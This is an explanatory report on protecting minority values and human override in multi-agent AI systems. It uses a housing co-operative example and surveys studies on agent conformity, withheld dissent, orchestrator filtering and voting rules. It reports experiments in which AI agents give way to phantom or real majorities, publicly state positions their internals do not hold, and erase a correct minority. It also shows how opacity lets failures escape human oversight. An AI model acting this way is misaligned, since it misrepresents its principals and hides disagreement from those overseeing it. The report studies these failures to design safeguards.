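# Rules for protecting minority values and human override in multi-agent AI systems

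## What these rules are meant to protect

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. It plans a step towards a goal, acts through software tools such as a calendar or a payment account, observes what happened and plans again. This loop distinguishes an agent from a single prompt to a chatbot, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, for the Australian government. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when one agent's actions can change what another does or knows, whether through messages, a shared file or a joint vote. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Often one agent, the orchestrator, assigns work to the others and combines their results.

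When multi-agent AI systems make decisions for many people at once, minority values and human override can be lost. Minority values are whatever a smaller part of the affected people hold important. Human override is the power of an authorised person to pause, stop, change or reverse what the agents do. The European Union's AI Act makes this power a legal requirement for high-risk systems. Most of the rules proposed to protect them, such as vetoes, waiting periods and rotating chairs, come from human institutions.

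A multi-agent system can easily preserve human override while failing to protect minority values, or the reverse. For example, a group of agents might stop as soon as someone tells them to, but still have passed over the same three people every week for a year. Another group might weigh everyone's wishes carefully, but complete an irreversible sale while everyone is asleep and unable to stop it.

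### Eight members and a common room

In a hypothetical housing co-operative, each of the eight members has an agent. Every week the agents decide by simple majority how the members will use the common room, and an orchestrator turns the result into a schedule. Five members want the room for events such as film nights and birthdays, and three want it for prayer. Events win five to three every week, so the three members lose all 52 votes in a year, even though every agent represents its member accurately and the orchestrator counts the votes correctly.

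Later, someone proposes selling the room. The members can fix a bad week the following week, but they cannot undo a completed sale.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that works on agents representing individual people, separates preferences (what someone likes in the near term) from goals (what they are trying to achieve) and values (the principles they want respected along the way). An agent can trade away a member's preference for seven o'clock over eight without harm. But the three could lose any place to pray, which is more than a preference, and an agent that treats the two alike has already misrepresented its principal.

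### When a minority should give way

The agents might disagree about how many people the fire rules allow in the room, with seven reporting forty and one reporting thirty. In that case, all eight should accept the figure on the certificate on the wall, even if it is thirty.

If nobody can find the certificate, the number of people who hold a view is itself some evidence for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's treatment of disagreement suggests that someone who learns that many equally well-placed people disagree with them should probably lower their confidence. The mathematics behind this is Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters are equally competent, each is right more often than not, and they err independently, then a majority is right more often than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. Five voters who are each right 60% of the time produce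 a correct majority about 68% of the time. The philosopher Christian List, in conversation with Franklin and Rachman (2026) in *Q&A*, describes a classroom example from the 1990s. Nicholas Miller, a social-choice theorist, took a class's most common answer to each multiple-choice exam question and graded the set as if one student had written it. The set scored much higher than the average student.

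The theorem applies only if a right answer exists apart from the vote and the voters' errors are independent. Eight agents built on the same model may not meet the second condition because, as Reid and colleagues point out, a flaw in a shared specification appears in every copy.

The three members who want the room for prayer on Friday evenings can accept every fact that the five put forward, including how many people come to film nights, and still hold that the room should be theirs. The philosopher Charles Stevenson called this a disagreement in attitude, as opposed to a disagreement in belief. According to a summary from Oxford University Press, scientific methods can normally settle disagreements in belief, but people who agree on all the facts may still be in conflict. Outvoting the three gives them no reason to think they were mistaken about what matters to them.

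This does not justify protecting everything that someone calls a value. *Value Pluralism* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that someone can believe there are several distinct moral values without believing that all value systems are equally true. Values also depend on beliefs about facts. If the three want the room only because they mistakenly think the chapel down the road has closed, evidence that it is open should change their minds.

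Real disputes usually mix the two. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) observes that part of the disagreement may be over which facts matter and how. For example, attendance figures seem decisive to someone who thinks a shared room should serve the most people, but irrelevant to someone who thinks it should serve those with nowhere else to go.

*Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) proposes a way for software to tell conflicts of values from unclear cases. Several agents each give a verdict and written reasons. If the reasons are similar but the verdicts differ, the agents probably read the case the same way and weigh values differently, so the system sends the case to a human. If both differ, the case is probably unclear, and the system looks for more context first. Wawer and Chudziak ran a preliminary check on 600 items from a hate-speech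 dataset, using five agents prompted to take different perspectives, such as harm or free expression. Disagreement among human annotators on the same items, measured from 0 to 1, averaged 0.78 where the agents' reasons were similar but their verdicts differed, and 0.75 where both differed, which is a tiny gap. It was lower where the agents' verdicts agreed, averaging 0.64 with similar reasons and 0.35 with different ones, so split verdicts seem to track human disagreement. But the check hardly shows that the method can tell a conflict of values from an unclear case, since annotators can disagree for either reason.

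### Values without a common scale

An orchestrator needs some way to combine what it receives, and the obvious one is to have each agent score the options and then add up the scores. Suppose each agent rates both uses of the room from 0 to 10. The five rate events 6 and prayer 2, and the three rate prayer 9 and events 1, so prayer wins 37 to 33. But if the five agents' software translated their members' enthusiasm for events into a 7 instead of a 6, events would win 38 to 37, even though nothing about the members had changed.

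Besides the problem of comparing people, philosophers worry about a problem that arises even for one person choosing alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two things incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. The standard argument for such cases uses small improvements. Suppose a member cannot rank an evening of prayer above or below a film night. If the two were exactly equal, adding free popcorn would make the film night better than the evening of prayer. Hardly anyone thinks it would. So the two are not equal, and since neither is better, they are incommensurable.

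The philosopher Joseph Raz adds that part of having some goods is refusing the comparison. People offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month will usually feel insulted. Raz thinks that a person who weighs companionship against money is not capable of that kind of companionship, which is different from concluding that companionship is worth more. The three members might react similarly if the orchestrator offered them a rent rebate for each missed prayer.

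Many philosophers disagree. Some hold that the options are comparable and that people merely lack the knowledge to compare them. John Broome argues that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is, and that this vagueness explains the hard cases. Ruth Chang thinks that such options are comparable because they stand in a fourth relation, "on a par". She also objects that Raz makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person has joined.

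This dispute has limited practical importance for the co-operative. If the true ranking is unknown or vague, the orchestrator still has no authoritative weight to use, so whoever picks one in effect makes the decision. *The Specification Trap* (2025) goes further. It takes Isaiah Berlin's claim that basic values share no common measure and applies it to AI. On that view, correct weights do not exist, and any single scoring function must weight values arbitrarily, treat them inconsistently from case to case, or leave some out. The case for protecting a minority does not depend on Berlin's claim, because even if every value fit on one scale, splitting the room 52 to nil would be hard to justify.

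Most AI research has proceeded as if the scale existed. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values. They found that 90% treated values as measurable, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% named no specific group whose values should count. They gathered the papers by following citations to four well-known works that centre on training models with human feedback. Some of the tilt towards preferences therefore comes from the sampling, but the 91% is hard to explain that way. The practical danger is that one blended standard carries the preferences of dominant groups and suppresses the rest, which *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) calls tyranny of the majority.

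Designers can respond by making a system's outputs more varied. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, contrasts this with procedural standing, which means that affected people can influence, contest, veto or appeal decisions about the system. Even if the orchestrator mentioned prayer warmly in every weekly summary, the three members would still have no standing. Rules that provide vetoes, turns and appeals try to give them that standing.

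### When the two aims collide

Whether human override protects a minority depends largely on who controls it. A person can step in when the agents have gone wrong, but can also cancel a decision that protects the minority. Suppose the co-operative adopts turn-taking and the prayer group gets its first Friday. The chair, who is one of the five, holds the only stop button and cancels the schedule. The agents have obeyed a human, as their designers intended, and the minority has lost its only protection. An outside company that operates the software could do the same without knowing about the dispute.

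A minority veto can also interfere with human override, because if any three members can veto anything, they can veto a stop. A stop is never quite neutral, since it leaves some state of affairs in place. Halting the sale keeps the room for everyone, but halting the weekly schedule might leave the door locked or the events group in possession of the room.

Giving an outsider the power to override an AI system helps less than one would hope. EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, describes an experiment in which human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were just as likely to follow the advice whether or not the developers had programmed the system for fairness. The experiment involved AI advisers, not groups of agents, but it counts against the assumption that people who can overrule a system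 will do so to protect those it treats badly.

### What changes when agents work in groups

In *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems*, Pesare, Hose and colleagues (2026) describe three kinds of opacity that grow with the number of agents. The paper is conceptual and has no experiments, but the distinctions are useful.

Behavioural opacity means that the outcome arises from the interaction between agents, so nobody can infer it from any single agent. Each of the eight agents might report its principal's wishes faithfully, while the orchestrator summarises all eight submissions in a paragraph saying that members broadly favour events. Pesare and colleagues list this filtering of minority views among the risks of central orchestrators. They propose that agents instead deliberate directly with one another and pass any remaining disagreement to a human. Direct deliberation risks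 conformity, in which agents move towards the position their peers appear to hold without new evidence for it. Experiments on this include *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) and *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026).

Attributional opacity makes it hard to tell who is responsible for a harm, so a minority may have nowhere to take its complaint. When the three ask who dropped prayer from the schedule, the cause may be one agent's wording, the orchestrator's summary, a default setting or some mixture of these. In the interview with Franklin and Rachman, List describes responsibility gaps, where nobody can trace a harm to any particular person.

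Control opacity means that a person has few points where they can usefully step in. The orchestrator gives its instructions in ordinary language, so a misreading there can spread to every agent without raising an error. Speed makes this worse because a failure can cascade before a human can react. Size also makes it worse, since eight agents form 28 possible pairs and eighty form 3,160. Control opacity threatens override directly, while the other two probably do more harm to minorities, who have to show that the system passed them over before anyone will act.

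### Who is able to enforce a rule

A rule also needs someone able to enforce it. Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and trusts them because it knows where they came from. For example, a co-operative that rents and administers all eight of its agents can impose any rule on them and switch them all off.

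Governance is federated when several parties bring their own agents and accept shared rules, and trust between the parties depends on the agreement or a mediating platform. If each member's agent comes from a different supplier, the co-operative can bar an agent from the weekly vote but may be unable to inspect it or shut it down.

Open environments, such as the public internet, have no central authority, and parties start from distrust and verify what they can. In the sale, the co-operative would enter such an environment as soon as its agents began dealing with the agents of unknown buyers. A stop order would apply only to the co-operative's own agents, and it would not cancel a signed contract. The members' rules may therefore give them the least control over the decision that is hardest to undo.

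Reid and colleagues consulted industry in mid-2026 and reported that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare, with coding tools the main exception. This is partly why most of the rules below are still proposals, with little testing on AI agents.

| Rule | What it takes in | What it does | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected dissent | Each agent's position and reasons, ideally from before it sees the others' | Keeps minority positions in view up to the final decision | Minority values |
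| Turn-taking | Current votes and a record of past losses | Gives more weight to those who have lost before | Minority values in repeated decisions |
| Rotation of authority | A list of eligible holders and a timetable or lottery | Moves the orchestrator's or chair's role from one holder to the next | Minority values, against a lasting grip by one party |
| Veto, high threshold or opt-out | An objection, or a count of support | Blocks a decision that would otherwise pass, or exempts the objector | Minority values, above all in irreversible decisions |
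| Cooling-off period | An approved decision | Delays execution for a fixed time, during which someone can cancel | Human override, and time for a minority to object |
| Conflict procedure | A dispute between agents or principals | Follows steps fixed in advance, up to a person or body with more authority | Both |
| Power to stop or overrule | An order from an authorised person | Pauses, stops, changes or reverses what agents do | Human override |

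## How minority positions are lost and kept when agents confer

Suppose the co-operative's eight agents talk before they vote on how to use the common room. At the start, three want Friday evenings kept for prayer. A few rounds later, all eight recommend film nights, and the orchestrator reports a unanimous decision. No new facts have come up, and none of the members has changed their mind.

A minority position can be lost in steps. Each agent first forms a judgment from its own principal's instructions, then reads the other agents' messages and infers what the group thinks. The inference may be wrong, because messages can be vague and some agents write more than others. An agent that thinks it is in the minority changes its public statement, the others read this as further support for the majority, and after a round or two the record shows agreement. Social psychologists use the term pluralistic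 ignorance for a similar pattern in people, who sometimes go along with a position they privately reject because they think everyone else holds it.

The final count is the same whether a good argument persuaded the three agents or they simply conformed. To tell these apart, researchers have to record what each agent would have answered alone.

### Majorities that exist only in the comments

*Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called Phantom-Bench, which contains 480 short cases from financial compliance, content moderation, hiring, health privacy and workplace safety. Four copies of the same model each decide whether to proceed, block or send the case for further review, and the facts of each case support one of these decisions. In one case, a bank officer reviews a $5 million transfer that passes through several new anonymous wallets. The client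 has filed all the forms but explains the route only vaguely, so the right decision is further review.

Each agent faces every case under five conditions. It first decides alone. In the main condition, it also reads comments, supposedly from the other agents, that hint at a wrong answer without stating a vote. One such comment is that the client's paperwork is complete. The agent then gives its decision and its guess about what the others privately think. A third condition adds the decisions that the other agents actually made alone. The remaining two are controls, one with comments that favour no answer and one with a direct statement that most of the other agents support the wrong answer.

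All nine models did worse after the hints, with drops of 12.7 to 47.8 percentage points. The last column of the table gives the share of cases in which at least three of the four agents were right on their own but at most one was still right after the hints.

| Model | Right alone | Right after hints | Right after seeing the others' private decisions | Group went from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
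| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | 61.2% | 78.2% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.3% | 62.2% | 78.1% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.7% | 66.0% | 78.7% | 9.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 73.1% | 42.1% | 72.5% | 43.3% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80.1% | 57.9% | 80.4% | 22.9% |
| Phi-4 | 76.0% | 59.3% | 75.3% | 17.1% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 63.7% | 47.0% | 62.0% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 59.8% | 56.1% | 13.5% |
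| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.0% | 29.2% | 77.1% | 47.3% |

Extra text alone does not explain the drop. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the hinted wrong answer in 6.5% of decisions after bland comments and in 19.4% after hints. It chose that answer in 15.1% of decisions after the flat statement about a majority, so hints swayed this model slightly more than an open claim. Three other models showed the same order, with smaller gaps. Qwen 2.5 7B followed each kind of pressure about 60% of the time.

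The evidence for the inference step is weaker. The agents guessed wrongly what the others privately thought in 56% to 77% of cases, but the models that misjudged the group most were not the ones that shifted most. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest rate of wrong guesses and a fairly low rate of group failure, while Qwen 2.5 7B had the lowest rate of wrong guesses and the highest rate of failure. Sheshanarayana and colleagues accept that their averages cannot show whether the guesses cause the decisions. The benchmark's designers also made the comments lean towards the wrong answer, so an agent that noticed the lean read them correctly. It went wrong by treating the comments as a fair sample of what the others had concluded, and any agent that sees only an orchestrator's summary could easily do the same.

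Showing agents the others' private decisions led most of those that had switched from a right answer to a wrong one to switch back. Mistral Small did so every time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 95% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B did so only 62% of the time, and its overall accuracy ended lower than it had been after the hints.

This is encouraging for a group whose majority is imaginary. However, the private decisions in Phantom-Bench were mostly right, so an agent that follows whatever majority it sees would also recover. The three prayer agents face a real majority, and publishing the first votes would confirm that five members want events. That might put more pressure on the three than a vague comment did.

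The comments in Phantom-Bench were also fixed in advance, so the agents never argued with each other. The six open models are small or mid-sized and date from 2024 and early 2025, but the result for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a 2026 model, suggests the problem persists.

### What remains after an agent gives way

An agent that gives way might have changed its view or only its statement. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) looked for the difference inside four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The models answered questions that require an unstated intermediate step. For example, naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is requires identifying Spain before answering "Madrid". After an agent had answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as "Rome". Ni and Zou then read the model's internal activity as it answered again, using a method that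 estimates which words the model is close to producing.

In three of the four models, the original middle step was still readable in agents that gave way. On a scale where 0 means no more readable than an unrelated entity and 1 is the maximum, Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.85, Gemma-4-E4B 0.24 and Qwen3.6-27B 0.22. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.03, and its agents gave way on 90% of questions, compared with 8% to 39% for the other models.

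Ni and Zou rightly do not treat a step that can be read from a model's internals as a belief. In the two Qwen models, the original step had some influence on the answer. When the researchers artificially strengthened it, agents returned to their first answer in 41% and 19% of attempts, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated step. Strengthening the original step had no effect in the other two models. When three copies of a model debated freely, counting the answers read from their internals was no more accurate in the first round than counting their stated answers.

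In a side experiment, the researchers replaced the agent's own earlier answer, which it could normally see in the transcript, with a note that it had submitted one. Qwen3.5-4B then abandoned its answer on 89% of questions instead of 8%. The rate also rose for Qwen3.6-27B, from 39% to 73%, and for Gemma, from 25% to 36%, but it fell for Llama, from 90% to 71%. For most of these models, then, seeing its first answer helps an agent keep it, and a designer who trims old messages to save space may remove that support without noticing.

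### How much silence a group can afford

Some withheld dissent does no lasting harm, since other agents may speak up. In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out how much withheld dissent a group can tolerate before a correct minority disappears.

Take a few agents with the right answer in a group where nearly everyone has the wrong one. In each round, each of them sees a majority against it. With probability c it states the majority's answer instead of its own, and having done so, it adopts that answer as its own with probability a. The minority therefore shrinks at the rate c × a. With probability 1 − c the agent speaks up. Open disagreement makes agents on both sides reconsider, and γ is the net rate at which this moves them to the right answer. The minority therefore grows at the rate (1 − c) × γ. It gains ground only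 if the second rate exceeds the first, which means that c must stay below

c* = γ / (γ + a).

If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the threshold is about 0.55, so a correct minority could win the group over even if its members kept quiet half the time. If agents never adopted positions they voiced only for show, a would be zero, and the minority could still win at any level of withholding short of total silence.

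The model assumes that agents who reconsider tend to move towards a right answer. It sets γ = ρ(2r − 1), where ρ is how readily agents reconsider and r is the chance that they end up right. Mansuri and colleagues do not apply this to values, but setting r to one half, so that reconsideration favours neither side, shows roughly what would happen. Then γ and the threshold are both zero. Speaking up no longer helps the minority grow, and the minority shrinks every time an agent withholds its view and adopts the majority's. If this extrapolation holds, the prayer group would lose more by staying silent than someone who is right about the fire rules.

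To test the model, the researchers had five agents act as a hiring panel. A shared briefing listed more findings in favour of the weaker candidate, and only the agents' pooled private notes showed that the other candidate was stronger. Over three rounds, each agent published a recommendation and could reveal one private note at a time. Each also gave an answer in a separate query that no other agent saw. The experiment used nine AI models, including several from 2026, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash.

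Agents kept quiet less often when told that a lone correct dissent was worth more than agreement, and more often when told that the team valued cohesion. The further withholding rose above a group's threshold, the less the discussion improved on a simple vote. The same relation appeared on a set of group puzzles and a set of medical diagnoses, but was unclear on questions that needed several steps of research.

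Telling agents to speak up solves only part of the problem, because an agent may sincerely state a view it has just adopted from the others. In a follow-up with four models, the researchers controlled how often agents withheld their private answers. Forcing agents always to follow the majority in public nearly eliminated the benefit of discussion. Forcing them never to do so helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the other three already said in public what they answered in private. Models that reason at length before answering withheld less, but they adopted the majority's answer more often and mostly revealed evidence that supported their own recommendation. Groups gained more from discussion when Mansuri and colleagues switched this reasoning off.

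### When there is no right answer

All the results so far concern questions with a right answer. The best evidence on values comes from Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*. They gave 25 agents roles such as nurse, retiree or shop owner and had them discuss abortion, climate policy, immigration or whether politics should move left. Twelve agents started on each side and one was neutral. In each of ten rounds, every agent read what others had written and wrote two or three sentences, which a separate model scored on a scale from strongly against to strongly for.

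The researchers also ran every set of agents alone, with each agent rereading only its own previous reply. Even with no one to conform to, the agents lost 44% of the spread in their opinions on average, almost all of it between the first and second rounds. Part of this loss may come from the instructions, since agents were told only in the first round to match the strength of their wording to their assigned position. The rest presumably comes from the model's own leanings, which no rule about discussion can fix.

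In 98 of 108 group runs, discussion left opinions closer together than when the same agents worked alone. Each group began with two equal camps on a question where neither side could be shown to be wrong, but in 53 runs every agent that still held a position ended on the same side. In 21 of those, all 25 agents finished at the same extreme. All three models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the rates may differ for current frontier models. Fadel and colleagues point out that larger models are not necessarily more independent, since more accurate models also tend to share more of their mistakes.

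Agents sometimes change their answers simply because of how many peers disagree. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, told agents what percentage of their peers disagreed but gave no arguments. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70% opposed it, but GPT-4o-mini could change when only a minority did. In the co-operative, five of each prayer agent's seven peers (71%) oppose it, which is just above Gemini's threshold.

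The direction of a question also mattered. Agents that had affirmed a core value held on to it under pressure, but agents that had denied one were easily talked into it. For attitudes, the pattern was reversed. Both models are now old, and the exact thresholds are probably a poor guide to newer ones, but it would be worth checking whether the co-operative's agents respond differently to "Should Friday evenings be for prayer?" and "Should Friday evenings be for films?".

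### Who hears whom

An agent can only conform to views that reach it, so the pattern of connections between agents might protect a minority. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026), seven agents judge whether a claim is true. After each round, software computes each agent's new position as a weighted average. The agent's own view is weighted by α times its stated confidence, and each neighbour's view by 1 − α times that neighbour's confidence. The agent then takes the side with more than half of the total weight.

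Suppose that all agents are equally confident and α is 0.75. A lone dissenter with two neighbours has 0.75 on its side and 0.5 against, so it keeps its position. With six neighbours it has 0.75 against 1.5 and changes its position, although α is the same. In the co-operative, a prayer agent that heard all seven others would have 0.75 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.25 on its side and 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 against. With slightly less confidence on the minority's side, this tie would become a majority against the agent's position.

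For factual questions, more connections between agents seem to help on average. On 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, groups of GPT-4o agents with α at 0.75 reached agreement in 5.1 rounds when each agent had two neighbours and in 3.4 rounds when each had six. Accuracy rose from 79% to 85%, but so did the risk of confident mistakes. A dispute over values offers no accuracy to gain, so faster agreement only gives the minority less time to make its case.

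Han and colleagues also tested groups in which six agents report to a central hub, much as agents report to an orchestrator. A GPT-4o hub agreed with 87% of the reports from other GPT-4o agents and with 74% of those from GPT-3.5 agents. They interpret this as bias towards the hub's own model, but the gap may instead reflect the tendency of copies of a model to reach the same judgments. Either way, a member whose agent runs on a different model from the orchestrator's has some reason to check the orchestrator's summaries. Accuracy also depended mostly on the hub, and stronger agents did not compensate for a weak hub.

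Network shape had less effect in the experiment on contested topics. Fadel and colleagues compared a group in which every agent read all 24 others, a "small-world" network in which each read about six, mostly near neighbours, and a network of two dense clusters with few links between them. One side disappeared in 21 of 36 runs with full connection, 20 with clusters and 12 in the small world. The only clear difference in the spread of opinion was between full connection and the small world, and it faded when the researchers used agents' declared positions instead of the scores. Because those two networks also differ in how much each agent reads, the experiment cannot show whether shape itself made the difference. A sparser network may delay the loss of a minority position, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

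### Blind first votes

The simplest remedy is for each agent to record its position and reasons before it sees anyone else's. In the contested-topic discussions, 62% to 69% of the eventual loss had already happened by the second round, the first in which agents could read one another. A vote taken after even a little discussion would have missed most of the original disagreement. Fadel and colleagues therefore recommend collecting judgments before any interaction and treating what agents say afterwards as arguments, not as further votes.

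An agent should also be able to see its own first vote, given what happened when Ni and Zou hid it. It is less clear how much it should see of the others' votes. Full disclosure corrects a false impression of the majority, as in Phantom-Bench, but also shows a real minority how outnumbered it is. The orchestrator could pass on the others' reasons without the numbers. This would probably help with agents that respond to bare percentages, but it would not be enough, because the agents in the contested-topic experiment converged even though they saw only each other's reasoning.

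It may be safest to seal the first votes until the discussion ends and then publish them next to the final ones. A member could see that her agent first voted for prayer and later for films, and ask what changed. This requires one extra message per agent. It protects the record of what the three wanted, but they would still lose five to three. Changing the outcome would take a different kind of rule, such as one that gives more weight to those who have lost before.

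### Speaking order and devil's advocates

A language model's answer can depend on which argument it reads first. To counter this, Fadel and colleagues have each agent answer twice, once with each side's arguments first. The agent's position changes only if both answers move the same way, and then only by the smaller of the two moves. Their rules for presenting arguments also remove names, merge near-duplicate arguments and add a note that the number of arguments is not itself a reason. If a side has shrunk to 30% or less of both an agent's neighbours and the whole group, the software shows that side's recent arguments again.

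When an agent has kept the same position for two rounds, a separate writer argues the opposite case as a devil's advocate. The agent then answers once more.

This package did best of the remedies that Fadel and colleagues tested. It preserved more spread of opinion than the unprotected discussion in 84 of 108 runs. Only 5 runs ended in what the study classed as full consensus or one-sided agreement, compared with 53 without the package. Opinions still lost at least half their original spread in 91 runs, on average about one round later than without the package.

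Nobody has tested the balanced order, the repeated arguments and the devil's advocate separately, so it is unclear which of them produced the effect. I worry less about using a devil's advocate to check a complacent majority than about applying it to everyone, because it then challenges any agent that stands firm, including the last one defending its position.

A human committee would normally appoint one only against the prevailing view. Under the package, agents also became more moderate: their distance from neutral typically fell by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. A group of mild agents on both sides counts as diverse, but a member with a firm religious commitment might not recognise her position in it.

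### Prompts that hold an agent to its own view

Designers can also try to make each agent hold more firmly to its initial view. In one method from the same experiment, Private Anchor, an agent writes a reply that no other agent sees before it writes its public one. The software estimates how far the agent should trust its own view, and raises that estimate when several neighbours have just shifted their views together without giving reasons. The prompt for the public reply then instructs the agent to give its own view that much weight. This method takes four or five model calls per agent in each round, compared with one in an ordinary discussion.

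Private Anchor kept a wider range of positions in the public discussion in 65 of 108 runs and delayed the collapse by about a round. But 46 runs still ended with full consensus or one-sided agreement. That delay helps only if the discussion stops in time, so Fadel and colleagues advise combining such defences with a limit on the number of rounds.

A simpler method asks each agent to begin with an observation from its own role and does not accept agreement as a reason. It kept positions more spread out in 74 runs. It also made the agents sound much more distinct, and by the last round a simple classifier could identify an agent's role from its text 74% of the time, up from 18%. But runs in which roles became easier to recognise did not reliably keep more disagreement, and 47 runs still ended in consensus or on one side. For example, the prayer group's agent might mention the mosque and the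 festival calendar in every message but still vote for film night.

### Different models for different values

If copies of one model drift in the same direction, running the agents on different models may help. An experiment from April 2026 tried this in 120 deliberations about child welfare and housing policy, with each agent judging the options from an assigned value perspective. When all the agents ran on the same model, they tended to choose the same option regardless of perspective. Giving each perspective its own model, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, reduced first-choice concentration, a measure of how much the agents' top choices cluster on one option, from 70.9% to 46.1% for child welfare and from 46.0% to 22.9% for housing.

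These effects are large for a change that requires no new discussion rules. But different models may disagree because of their own quirks rather than the values they are supposed to represent. The researchers therefore had a stronger model judge whether each agent's reasoning followed from its assigned values, and gave more weight to agents that did well. On child welfare, where one option dominated, concentration fell further, to 40.8%. On housing, where the options were more evenly matched, it rose to 26.6%, because the agents with the best-rated reasoning clustered on one option. Weighting by the quality of reasoning also reduces the influence of a member whose agent argues poorly, although the quality of the argument is a poor measure of how much the matter means to her.

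The same project tried three versions of the Delphi method, and all three failed. In this method, panel members answer separately, read a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. It depends on people adjusting their views gradually, but models with 8 billion parameters tended either to ignore a counter-argument or to give in completely. Larger models might do this better.

Mixing models also slows agreement on facts. When Han and colleagues combined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o agents, the group took longer to converge than a group of identical agents. A co-operative whose members bring agents from different suppliers would automatically get some of this variety, along with the weaker control that comes with it.

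### Deliberation without a coordinator

Pesare and colleagues propose replacing the orchestrator with direct deliberation, which combines several of these ideas. Each agent starts from a different position and talks to every other agent, while software measures how far apart their positions are. The system uses this measure to decide when to stop, and if the discussion stalls or splits into camps, it nudges the agents towards a compromise. A person decides whatever the agents cannot settle.

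Their example is a news summary of a climate summit. One agent stresses energy independence, another the need for climate action, and a third the concerns of developing countries. The agents exchange findings, and the summary reports where they differ. The summary would still omit any group whose concerns nobody assigned to an agent. The co-operative avoids this problem because each of its agents represents an actual member.

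The design is untested, and other experiments give reason for caution. Fadel and colleagues saw the greatest loss of spread, 86% on average, when every agent was connected to every other. The nudges could make this worse. Splitting into camps may accurately reflect eight people who want different things from one room, and a compromise does not always exist.

A more serious weakness is that the system asks a person for help only when it detects disagreement. If the three prayer agents have already conformed, the measure indicates success and no person learns of the dispute. Blind first votes would be an easy fix. The system could compare the final positions with the first ones and send the case to a person whenever a position had disappeared without a stated reason, even if the agents all seemed to agree at the end.

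## Taking turns on repeated decisions

Majority vote does not take earlier results into account, so the co-operative's prayer group never wins an evening. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that a fixed 51% of voters makes 100% of the decisions. Even a minority can win every time if the other voters are divided. Borodin and Lueger (2026), in *Online Temporal Voting*, imagine friends who choose a restaurant every week. A third of them always want pizza, and they always get it because the rest hate pizza but cannot agree on anything else.

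Perpetual voting rules choose each outcome using both the current votes and the history of earlier ones. Lackner (2020) introduced the term in *Perpetual Voting*. Voters approve every option they could accept, and the votes of those who have lost more often usually count for more. Keeping a record of past losses would be tedious for a committee, but software agents can do it with almost no effort.

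### Eight weeks in the common room

One of Lackner's rules gives each voter a weight of 1/(1+s), where s is the number of past decisions that went her way. Everyone starts with a weight of 1.

| Week | Weight for events | Weight for prayer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 3 × 1 = 3 | Events |
| 2 | 5 × 1/2 = 2.5 | 3 × 1 = 3 | Prayer |
| 3 | 5 × 1/2 = 2.5 | 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 | Events |
| 4 | 5 × 1/3 = 1.67 | 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 | Events |
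| 5 | 5 × 1/4 = 1.25 | 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 | Prayer |
| 6 | 5 × 1/4 = 1.25 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 | Events |
| 7 | 5 × 1/5 = 1 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 | Tie, which events take |
| 8 | 5 × 1/6 = 0.83 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 | Prayer |

Events get five evenings and prayer gets three, in proportion to their numbers. If the tie in week 7 went to prayer, events would get week 8 and the split would be the same. The pattern repeats every eight weeks, so over a year events get 33 evenings and prayer gets 19, instead of events getting all 52 and prayer getting none.

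The majority gets fewer evenings it approves under the new rule. If a member scores one point each time she gets an evening she approves, majority vote scores 40 points over eight weeks and the new rule scores 34, because the five lose 15 points and the three gain only 9. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) studies how large this drop in the total can become. In the co-operative it is 15%, which seems reasonable to accept in order to end a permanent shut-out.

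### What a fair share means

Lackner defines a voter's satisfaction as the number of past decisions whose outcome she approved. Her support in a decision is the share of voters who approve the most popular option among those she approves, and her quota is the sum of her support over all decisions so far. A member of the prayer group has support of 3/8 each week, so her quota after eight weeks is 3, which equals her satisfaction in the table. A dry spell is a run of decisions in which she approves none of the outcomes, and the prayer group's longest is two weeks.

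Simple proportionality, the weakest test of a fair rule, applies when n voters make n decisions, their preferences never change and each approves exactly one option. Each group of voters who approve the same option must then win as many decisions as it has members. The 1/(1+s) rule passes this test, but majority vote fails it.

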